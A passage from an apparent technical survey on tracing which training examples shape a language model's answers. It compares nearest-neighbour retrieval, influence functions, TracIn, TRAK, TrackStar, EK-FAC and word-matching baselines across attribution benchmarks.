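In a second test, Hong and Roth trained smaller models to imitate the answers, with and without the explanations. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently helped, so the advantage of quoting the top sentence may depend on the predictor being able to see the explanation. In a further check, DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers and also benefited most from the reasoning. No people took part in either test. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results match human understanding, and a Quizbowl player would have much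 less time than a language model to read a long chain of reasoning.

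## How the training examples behind an answer are found

A training example may appear under an answer because it resembles the user's question or because it changed the model's answer. These can be different examples. Suppose a model answers "Henry David Thoreau" after training on forty questions about him. Deleting the one most like the user's question probably wouldn't change the answer, since thirty-nine others remain. A question about Ralph Waldo Emerson mislabelled "Thoreau" might have affected the answer more, even if its wording is quite different.

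### Retrieving similar examples

Nearest-neighbour retrieval looks for resemblance. After training, a program runs every training example through the model and stores its internal vector, usually from the layer just before the output. When a question arrives, the program takes the question's vector $f_q$ from the same layer and compares it with each stored vector $f_i$, often by cosine similarity:

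$$\cos(f_q,f_i)=\frac{f_q\cdot f_i}{\lVert f_q\rVert\,\lVert f_i\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths can change which example comes first. For the question vector $(1,0)$, the stored vector $(2,2)$ has a higher dot product than $(1,\,0.1)$, 2 versus 1, but a lower cosine similarity, 0.71 versus 0.995.

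The vectors come from the model, so the neighbours show which texts it represents in similar ways. But the formula uses no information about training. A developer could run the same search over questions the model never trained on, and some would probably score just as high.

Neighbours can also help to judge confidence. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the last step of several text classifiers with a vote among neighbours. Their program found the 75 nearest training examples at each layer and checked how the network had classified them. A prediction's conformity is the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class, so 300 out of 375 neighbours in a five-layer network gives 80%. The vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on the six tasks.

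The researchers then scored words by leave-one-out, but measured the fall in conformity rather than in the network's own confidence. On film reviews averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out. It also handled "terribly" better in phrases such as "terribly wonderful", where ordinary leave-one-out usually scored it as the most negative word in the review. However, when a review expressed the same opinion in four ways, conformity sometimes gave no word a significant score, because removing one expression barely changed the neighbours. The comparison relied largely on whether the highlights made sense to people, so it tested plausibility more than faithfulness.

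### Estimating the effect of one example

Influence functions estimate whether a training example changed the answer. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted the formula from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training examples and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures the model's error on example $z$. The goal of training is to find the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss, $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$. Here the gradient $\nabla$ describes how a loss changes with the parameters, rather than with a word's vector as in input attribution. The derivation has five steps.

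1. Give example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new parameters $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimize $R(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$. Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average, so $\varepsilon=-1/n$ removes $z$.
2. At a minimum, the gradient is zero:
$$0=\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon).$$
3. Write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta$ for the change in the parameters. If it is small, the gradients at the new parameters are approximately those at the old ones plus a correction proportional to $\Delta$:
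$$0\approx\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\big[\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)+\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta.$$
4. The first term is zero, because $\hat\theta$ already minimizes $R$. Drop $\varepsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\,\Delta$, which is the product of two small quantities, and solve for $\Delta$:
$$\Delta\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),\qquad H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta).$$
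5. Multiply by the gradient of the loss on the user's question $q$ to get the influence of $z$ on that loss:
$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Removing $z$ therefore changes the loss on $q$ by about $-\mathcal I(z,q)/n$.

The last factor, $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, gives the direction in which moving the parameters raises the loss on the training example fastest, and how fast it rises. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how quickly the average loss rises as the parameters move. Its inverse makes the estimated effect smaller in directions where a change would sharply raise the loss on the other examples. The first factor, $\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$, measures how much the loss on the question depends on the parameters. To explain a model's answer, a developer calculates this loss for that answer, whether or not it is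 correct.

Papers differ on what the sign of an influence score means. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive influence means that giving training example $z$ more weight raises the loss. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applied the method to text classifiers, a positive score means that removing $z$ would lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

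### The mean of three numbers

A model with one parameter is enough to compare the estimate with the truth. It trains on the values 1, 2 and 6, always predicts $\theta$, and has the loss $L(z,\theta)=\frac12(\theta-z)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=3$. The gradient for a value $z$ is $\theta-z$, which is $-3$ for the value 6, and the Hessian is 1. With $\varepsilon=-\frac13$, the formula gives

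$$\Delta\approx-\left(-\tfrac13\right)\cdot1\cdot(-3)=-1,$$

so the estimated prediction without the 6 is 2. The true one is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

| Value removed | Distance from the prediction | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.67 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | −1.00 | −1.50 |

The true change is 1.5 times the estimate in every row. For $n$ values with mean $m$, removing $z$ gives

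$$\text{true change}=\frac{nm-z}{n-1}-m=\frac{m-z}{n-1},\qquad\text{estimate}=\frac{m-z}{n}.$$

The true change is therefore $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate. This factor is about 1.01 for 100 values and would be 1.00001 for the roughly 96,000 questions in the Quizbowl training set. The whole gap comes from the term dropped in step 4. Removing one of three values leaves a Hessian of $\frac23$ instead of 1, and dividing by $\frac23$ gives the correct change of $-1.5$.

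The table also shows that resemblance and influence can differ. The value 2 is closest to the prediction but affects it least, while 6 is the most distant and affects it most. A nearest-neighbour display would list 2 ahead of 6, the reverse of their order by influence.

Step 5 adds another approximation. If the right answer to $q$ is 2, the loss on $q$ is 0.5 with all three training values and 0.125 without the 6, a fall of 0.375. The formula predicts a fall of 1, which is impossible because it would make a squared error negative. With only three training values, removing one moves the parameter too far for a straight-line estimate to be accurate.

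More data does not solve the problem when a developer wants to know the effect of removing a whole group of examples. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing a group can change the parameters a lot, which makes the estimate less accurate. In the mean example, removing $g$ of $n$ values changes the prediction by $n/(n-g)$ times the sum of the individual estimates. If the group is half the data, the true change is double the estimate, however large $n$ is. Basu and colleagues add second-order terms to account for this, and in linear models the new estimates followed the true effects more closely.

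### What the Hessian adds to similarity

Koh and Liang compared influence with similarity in a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Some training images of a 7 made the model less likely to recognize another 7, because the model treated the two as very different. A plain dot product of the images did not detect this. When they left out the Hessian, every 7 in the training data appeared helpful. When they left out the training loss, many images that the model classified confidently appeared influential, although their true influence was close to zero.

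In another test, a neural network correctly identified a picture of a fish, and some of the training images that helped it most were of dogs. Those images may be a faithful explanation of the network's answer, but they are unlikely to convince a user.

Influence can be more useful to developers. Koh and Liang removed 20 children from a set of hospital records, leaving only four, three of whom had returned to hospital after discharge. A model trained on the remaining records made mistakes about other children. For one of these mistakes, the four remaining children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patients. The model's weights did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

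The estimates closely matched actual retraining in a linear classifier of handwritten digits. In a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, their correlation with actual retraining was 0.86, even though the network had not finished training and did not satisfy the formula's assumptions. These are that the parameters are at a minimum of the loss and that the Hessian is positive definite, meaning that the average loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both.

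The standard remedy is damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a positive number. Damping makes the calculation stable but changes the result. In the mean example, $\lambda=1$ would halve the estimated effect of removing the 6. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that such remedies shift the estimate away from the effect of removing an example. They add that retraining is partly random, so the effect of removing one example can vary from run to run.

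### Methods for large models

The full Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. For BERT, a language model from 2018 that is tiny by current standards, it would take about 12 petabytes of storage. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They approximate $s=H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ once for each question, then multiply $s$ by the gradient of each training example. One way to get $s$ is to start with $v=\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$ and repeat the update

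$$s_j=v+(I-H)\,s_{j-1},\qquad s_0=v.$$

With $v=1$ and $H=0.5$, this gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct value of 2. Each update needs only the product of $H$ with a vector, which a program can estimate from a few training examples. But it still has to compute a gradient for every training example, and each gradient has one entry per model parameter. The methods below simplify the Hessian, shorten the gradients, or both.

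**Gradient similarity** treats the Hessian as the identity matrix, so the score is the product of two gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), citing earlier work, notes that a few examples with very large gradients can dominate the results for every question. Using the cosine of the gradients instead removes the effect of their size.

**TracIn** follows the model through training. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the change in the loss on $q$ whenever the model trains on $z$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, so the loss on $q$ falls by about $\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Instead of repeating every step, the practical version adds up this product at saved copies of the model, called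 checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t\in C}\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

This treats the model as if it had trained on each example once between checkpoints. Many developers use only the last checkpoint to save time, which reduces TracIn to gradient similarity. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the checkpoint version gives two identical examples the same score. The original step-by-step version almost never does, because the model trains on them at different times.

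TracIn can disagree with an influence function about whether an example helped. Suppose the model in the mean example had checkpoints at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=3$, and the right answer to $q$ is again 2. At 0, the gradients for $q$ and for the value 6 are $-2$ and $-6$, and their product is 12. Training on the 6 there moves the prediction up towards 2. At 3, the gradients are 1 and $-3$, and their product is $-3$, because the 6 now pulls the prediction away from 2. With equal learning rates, the total is positive, so TracIn counts the 6 as helpful, even though it helped only early in training and the final model would have had a lower loss on $q$ without it.

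**TRAK** replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$f(q,\theta)\approx f(q,\hat\theta)+\nabla f(q,\hat\theta)\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

Influence is much easier to calculate in this linear model. TRAK also compresses the gradients with random projections and averages the results over several trained models. According to *TRAK* (2023), the method's accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits. Based on experiments with two older language models, BERT and mT5, the researchers expected the approximation to work for larger ones too.

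**TrackStar**, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), compresses the gradient $g$ of every training example and stores the results in an index. It replaces the Hessian with a table $R$ of how the entries of these gradients vary together, and then compares corrected gradients by cosine:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\cos\!\big(R^{-1/2}g(q),\,R^{-1/2}g(z)\big).$$

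Researchers used TrackStar to score all 365 million training passages of a model with 8 billion parameters. Several earlier methods first narrowed the candidates to texts that shared words with the question, so they could not find influential texts that shared none.

**EK-FAC** approximates the Hessian more closely. It works one layer at a time, as *Usable XAI* (2024) sets out:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\sum_l \nabla_l L(q)^\top\,(G_l+\lambda_l I)^{-1}\,\nabla_l L(z),$$

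where $G_l$ estimates the curvature of the loss for layer $l$, and $\lambda_l$ is the damping. This ignores interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its full $G_l$ would have a trillion entries. EK-FAC builds an approximation from two tables with a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, on the assumption that the two vary independently.

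*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to use EK-FAC for this purpose, on four language models with at least 810 million parameters. The researchers checked the estimates against a substitute for retraining, the proximal Bregman response function, which measures how the parameters would respond to a change in one example's weight if the model had to stay close to its current parameters and outputs. A good match with this function doesn't show that the estimates predict the effect of retraining the model from scratch. The study also covered only pretrained models, which have not had the further training that produces a chat assistant, so the scores can't explain why an assistant chose one reply over another.

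| Method | In place of the Hessian | Effect it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing | One more training step on the example |
| TracIn | Nothing | All the training steps on the example, sampled at checkpoints |
| TRAK | The curvature of a linear model | Removing the example, if the network is nearly linear |
| TrackStar | A table of how the compressed gradients vary together | Removing the example, without the effect of gradient size |
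| EK-FAC | Two small tables per layer | A change in the example's weight, with the model held near its current state |

### Do the costly methods find better examples?

Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared influence functions with methods that need less computation. They used two BERT classifiers, one that judged the sentiment of film reviews and one, trained on 10,000 examples, that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test inputs, the researchers removed the 50 or 500 highest-ranked training examples, retrained the model, and measured how far the probability of the model's original prediction fell. The table gives the average fall in percentage points.

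| Ranking | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Sentence pairs, 50 removed | Sentence pairs, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Nearest by distance | 2.8 | 54.0 | 10.2 | 26.6 |
| Nearest by cosine | 7.2 | 43.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 |
| Influence function | 5.4 | 52.6 | 4.2 | 40.7 |
| Gradient product | 5.8 | 51.6 | 2.2 | 44.6 |
| Gradient cosine | 8.2 | 52.8 | 3.0 | 27.9 |

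Removing 500 examples had a large effect with every method except random choice. The nearest neighbours did about as well as influence functions on sentiment but worse on sentence pairs. With 50 removed, the gradient-based methods were no better than chance on sentence pairs, while the neighbours had a modest effect. An interface would show far fewer than 50 examples, and we can't tell from the study whether the top three had any effect.

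The rankings by similarity and by gradients were only modestly correlated, but removing the top 500 examples in either ranking caused a large drop. So different sets of examples could support the same prediction. Gradient rankings with and without the Hessian were much more alike.

For the removal test, the researchers calculated influence only for the model's last layer, which took less than 0.01 seconds per test input. Using the top five layers took about five minutes, or six days for the whole sentiment test set, compared with 0.2 seconds for similarity. The rankings from one layer and from five were highly correlated. Because the test used only the last layer, the table gives no direct evidence about full influence functions, which required too much computation.

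Similarity also did well in a debugging test. The sentence-pair model often wrongly judged that one sentence followed from another because the two shared many words. The researchers checked whether the top-ranked training example for each error also had high word overlap. The average overlap was 0.56 for the nearest neighbours by cosine, 0.43 for influence functions and 0.40 for random examples. Gradient cosine reached 0.55, so influence functions probably did worse largely because of examples with large gradients.

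Similarity did much worse in a newer test on language models. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on different subsets of training data and checked how well each method predicted the resulting losses. They measured this with the linear datamodeling score, applied here to training examples instead of sentences in the context. On a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking, comparing the model's hidden vectors scored 3.9 on average over four datasets. Matching words with TF-IDF, a formula related to BM25, scored 10.0, and TracIn scored 11.3. LoGra, an influence method that approximates the Hessian much as EK-FAC does, scored 18.5.

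The different tasks may explain why similarity did so well in 2021. BERT's last layer had learned to separate two or three labels, so the nearest neighbours probably had the predicted label, and removing 500 of them would weaken the prediction. A language model's hidden vectors don't sort its training data by answer in this way.

Sun and colleagues' own method, AirRep, scored 26.2, still far below the maximum of 100. It compares texts by their vectors, but the program that produces the vectors is trained on the measured effects of training data. Measuring these effects took 10,000 fine-tuning runs with 1,000 examples each. Once trained, AirRep is about 80 times as fast as the gradient methods and uses about a fiftieth of the storage.

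### Letting stored examples make the prediction

A developer can avoid estimating influence by changing how the system decides. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, store its vectors for the training examples, and use a simpler classifier to make the final decision. They tried three classifiers. The first takes a vote among the training examples nearest to the question. The second, a decision tree, uses a series of rules to sort the question into a group of training examples, then takes a vote within the group. The third, which they call L-means, divides the training data into as many clusters as there are labels and uses the label of the nearest cluster.

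The researchers tested the classifiers on detecting toxic statements and judging sentence pairs, using vectors from three language models. The neighbour vote's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original network's in every case. L-means was up to 2.8 points less accurate than the original network.

The training examples that vote faithfully explain the wrapper's decision, because their votes determine it. They don't explain the original network's answer, which may be different. The explanation is complete only if the interface shows every example that voted. Showing only three of many neighbours gives the reader less to read, but most of those three might have a different label from the winning one.

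Su and colleagues also looked for training examples whose removal would change a decision. For the neighbour vote they always found such a set, as expected, since removing enough neighbours with the winning label must eventually change the vote. The median set had 211 examples for toxic statements and 77.5 for sentence pairs. L-means needed a median of 6,377 removals for toxic statements, out of about 6,900 training examples. For both methods the stored vectors stayed the same, although the network had learned to produce them from all the training examples, including the removed ones. The test therefore doesn't show whether retraining the network without those examples would change the decision.

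The method suits a guesser, which could choose its answer by a vote among old questions. It is harder to apply to a language model. Su and colleagues tested it only on classification and didn't study whether the examples help users.

### Searching the training data of a language model

*OLMoTrace* finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks these documents with BM25. It doesn't use the model's vectors or gradients. To search trillions of tokens quickly, it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Each step of a search halves the part of the list left to check, so searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

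Exact matching fails when the model changes the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace worked well on stretches of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On stretches of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

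The matches may also cover the less important parts of a response. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to trace a language model's answers to moral questions. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The decision's low share is not surprising because it contains few words, but most answers to trivia questions are also short. A match for "Colorado Springs" alone would return a huge number of documents, with no reason to prefer any one of them.

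Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, comes with a tool that searches its training data for examples similar to its output. Madsen and colleagues divided the training data into about 11 billion chunks and stored a vector for each one. A separate, smaller model produced these vectors, so a small neural network must convert Steerling's vector for a chunk of output into that model's format before they can be compared. The tool then retrieves the stored chunks whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the converted vector.

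The researchers call this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account", and say the Hessian calculation is intractable at their scale. They expect the search to find chunks about the same concepts as the output, because Steerling's training links its vectors to concepts people can name.

To save space, they compressed each stored vector from 4,096 bytes to 64, which still left an index of 808 gigabytes. They tested the compressed index by searching for 1,000 chunks already in it, and 96.8% of them appeared in the top ten results of their own search, so compression rarely hides an exact match. The test didn't use Steerling's output, so it doesn't measure how well the conversion between the two models works or whether the retrieved chunks affected what Steerling wrote.

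## When the retrieved examples did not shape the answer

Nearest-neighbour retrieval gives no reason to believe that the model learned an answer from the training example shown under it, though users may well assume so. Influence functions give a reason only under assumptions that neural networks usually violate.

### Assumptions that neural networks break

The influence formula assumes that training has minimized the model's loss, but developers usually stop training a neural network before that point. For example, if the model that predicts the mean of 1, 2 and 6 starts at 0 and takes one training step with a learning rate of 0.5, it reaches 1.5, halfway to the mean of 3. The table compares the formula's estimates at that point with the results of repeating the step without each value in turn.

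| Value removed | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.17 | +0.50 |
| 2 | −0.17 | +0.25 |
| 6 | −1.50 | −0.75 |

When the same model had reached its minimum, all three estimates were too small by the same factor, so their order was still right. Now the estimate for 6 is twice the true change, and the estimate for 2 has the wrong sign.

The formula also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, but a neural network's loss is nearly flat in many directions and curves downwards in some. Because the formula divides by the curvature, a curvature of 0.01 multiplies an example's effect by 100, while a curvature of −0.01 multiplies it by −100. Adding damping of 0.1 to the curvature changes these factors to about 9 and 11, so it stabilizes the estimates but also changes what they measure.

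### What influence functions estimate instead

In 2021, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also varied with the test input and with whether training used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Jacob Epifano and colleagues re-examined these experiments in 2023 and concluded that the procedures for checking the estimates may have caused the apparent fragility.

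In 2022, Juhan Bae and colleagues offered a different explanation. They agreed that influence-function estimates often match retraining poorly, but found that the estimates are often close to the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes the trained model after it has been pushed to do worse on the example, rather than a model that never saw the example. Other researchers later used it to check EK-FAC.

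The one-step model shows how different the two can be. If only the outputs have to stay close to their current values, a push against the value 2 means minimizing

$$\tfrac12(\theta-1.5)^2-\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2 .$$

The first term keeps the prediction near 1.5, and the second decreases as the error on 2 grows. The minimum is at 1.25, a change of −0.25. The formula's estimate of −0.17 therefore has the right sign for this question, even though training without the 2 would have changed the prediction by +0.25.

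Bae and colleagues argued that the estimates are still useful, for example for finding mislabelled training data. But telling a user that "the model learned this from the following example" makes a claim about the model's history, and the response function doesn't establish that claim.

### How much retraining varies

The formula also treats the effect of removing an example as fixed, but in 2025 work cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, that effect depended heavily on the randomness of retraining. Two experiments in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest how large this randomness can be. In the first, three copies of a model started from the same parameters and were trained on the same invented facts, with only the order of the data changed. Accuracy averaged 77.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 percentage points, though the copies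 agreed much more closely in most of the other settings. In the second, eight copies of an older model were retrained with nothing removed from the data, and they answered between 80% and 92% of the same 50 facts correctly.

A small effect is hard to detect against such variation. Suppose a developer trains $n$ models with an example and $n$ without it, and the probability of the answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an effect of size $\delta$ to be twice the standard error, the developer needs

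$$n=\frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points and the example changes the probability by 0.1 points, the comparison requires 7,200 models trained with the example and 7,200 trained without it. So even if an influence score for one document is right, nobody can check it by retraining a large language model.

One alternative is to keep the randomness fixed. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied methods that follow the actual training run and so don't assume that the model has reached a minimum. They measured an example's true effect by leaving it out of a single update and repeating all later updates in the original order. The remaining randomness came from the hardware and was small compared with the methods' errors.

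The largest error the researchers could correct came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which uses earlier gradients to adjust the size of each parameter's change. Accounting for AdamW improved the rank correlation between estimated and true effects in all four settings they tested. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.73 at the highest learning rate they tried. For Llama 3.2 1B, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest.

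Most of the remaining error came from assuming that the effect of removing an example was linear. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the example, so the scores are least reliable for text used early in a long training run. Deng and colleagues also measured only the true effect of leaving a document out of one update. The model could still learn the fact from that document on a later pass through the data.

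### Fact tracing and the success of BM25

Fact tracing is the attribution test closest to question answering. A model outputs a fact, and an attribution method ranks the training documents. The method scores well if it places the documents containing that fact at the top.

Ekin Akyürek and colleagues introduced a benchmark of this kind, FTRACE, in 2022. They trained a model on sentences with a missing piece and tested it on facts it hadn't known before training. BM25 found the supporting sentences more often than TracIn or nearest-neighbour retrieval. This was a poor result for the methods that use the model, because BM25 doesn't use it and would produce the same ranking for a model that had never seen the documents.

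Later methods for larger models still often missed the text that supports a fact. In the 2024 paper that introduced TrackStar, BM25 was still better at retrieving passages that state the fact, although the passages TrackStar retrieved had more effect on the model's predictions. In 2025, Laura Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30 to 55% of cases. A user would see perhaps three documents, so the supporting ones would usually be missing.

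BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the question, and influence rankings can also favour shared words. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to scoring documents against a single question, which makes the score respond to the question's wording as well as its meaning. They replace the model's answer in the influence formula with an internal signal for a concept, such as "evil". This suits a developer looking for the source of a general behaviour, but it would be harder to use for a trivia answer, because the developer would first need to find a signal for that particular fact.

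### A benchmark on which BM25 lost

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argued that FTRACE favours BM25 because the supporting sentences in FTRACE share so many words with the questions. They built a different test by putting consistent errors into the training data. For each of 20 answers, they took half of the training examples with that answer and changed it to the same wrong one, so that a cheese from Italy, for instance, came from Canada. They then collected new questions that the trained model always got wrong in the same way, such as which country Pietro Ferrero died in. The attribution methods had to find the altered examples behind these errors.

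The table gives the share of the correct documents that each method ranked in its top 50, on a small version of FTRACE and on the altered facts. LESS is based on the cosine of compressed gradients.

| Method | FTRACE, Pythia 1B | FTRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | Altered facts, Pythia 1B | Altered facts, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cosine of hidden vectors | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
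| Gradient product | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with the query, fell from first place to last on Pythia, but on Llama the gradient product did even worse than BM25. Similarity of hidden vectors, which doesn't measure influence, did as well as the best gradient method on the larger model. The result is therefore stronger evidence against word matching than for influence.

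Tracing the altered facts also differs from ordinary fact tracing. A training example about cheese may have taught the model to answer "Canada" in place of "Italy" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died, even though the example doesn't state where he died. The benchmark tests whether a method can find the examples that taught the model this substitution. BM25 would be unlikely to rank a sentence about cheese highly for a question about a death, because the two share few words.

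Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's top ten documents and retrained the models. On FTRACE, Llama 3.1 8B still gave 39% of the facts after they removed BM25's choices, but only 29% after they removed LESS's. Yet LESS had put just 4% of the supporting documents in its top 50. The two smaller models showed the same pattern, with differences of 5 and 13 points. The researchers don't report results for a model retrained with nothing removed, so it's unclear how much of each fall came from retraining alone. The difference between the methods still suggests that the documents stating a fact aren't always the ones that matter most to the model.

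### A benchmark with invented facts

FTRACE and DATE-LM differ in many ways, which makes it hard to explain why a method fails on one and not the other. Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called CATT in which they could change one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on made-up facts, so the model couldn't have learned them before.

In the first task, each fact is that a particular function always returns the same value. A training document might be a tutorial or a cheat sheet explaining that f2 returns v2 for any number. The test question is "The output of f2(67) is", and none of these documents contains that wording. The task has 50 functions, with between 1 and 50 documents about each.

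Another version added one distractor for each document. A distractor is a single line, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", that copies the question's wording and ends in the right answer but describes a different function.

Recall is the share of a function's $N$ documents that a method ranks in its top $N$. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
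|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TRAK with longer compressed gradients | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Gradient product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Cosine of hidden vectors | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Compression explains part of the fall in TRAK's recall from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The standard version reduces each document's gradient to 4,000 numbers. With about 127,000 numbers, recall still fell by nearly half.

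The number of training passes over each document also changed between the columns, along with redundancy. Yu and colleagues kept the length of training roughly constant, so the model was trained on each document 200 times when there was one document per fact and only four times when there were 50. Some of the decline could therefore come from having fewer passes.

BM25 did well because every function has a unique name, which appears in the question and in the right documents. The researchers acknowledge this and call for future tests without such shortcuts. BM25 also took only a few seconds to score 5,000 candidate documents on an ordinary processor, while the job that computed EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores took 39 hours on a graphics processor.

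The second task used rules for sorting objects. For example, a model might learn that luggage with a red strap goes to a queue called Birch, and then have to sort a "valise" after seeing only suitcases, bags and satchels. No gradient method had recall above 0.32 at any number of documents, while BM25 had perfect recall.

### How the important words get lost

A gradient method scores a document by combining a contribution from each of its tokens. Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens carry the evidence, mainly those that give the answer, and that the usual calculation makes their contributions very small.

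The cause is the loss function. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the model gives to the correct next token. An alternative is the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}}=(1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}} .$$

Once a model has learned that f2 returns v2, it assigns "v2" a high probability whenever it reads one of the documents. At $p=0.99$, the token's cross-entropy gradient is only 1% of its log-odds gradient. At $p=0.5$, which might be typical of an unremarkable word, it is half. The words that state a fact therefore count less towards the document's score when the model has learned the fact better.

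Suppose a document has 240 tokens, and the ten that give the answer contribute 1 each to the log-odds score. The other 230 contribute random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.2, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 3, and the answer tokens' total of 10 stands out. Under cross-entropy, with the probabilities above, the answer tokens contribute only 0.1, which is lost in the noise because the sum of the rest has a standard deviation of 1.5.

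Averaging over tokens causes another problem when documents differ in length. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a document about a function has around 240, so a matching word counts roughly 20 times as much in the distractor. On the version with distractors, changing the gradient product's loss to log-odds raised its average recall only from 0.00 to 0.05. Summing the token contributions instead of averaging them raised it to 0.85.

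Another weakness of TRAK is that it multiplies each document's score by the model's average uncertainty about the document's tokens. That uncertainty was about 0.008 for the documents about functions, which the model had nearly memorized, and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors. TRAK ranked a distractor first for every question.

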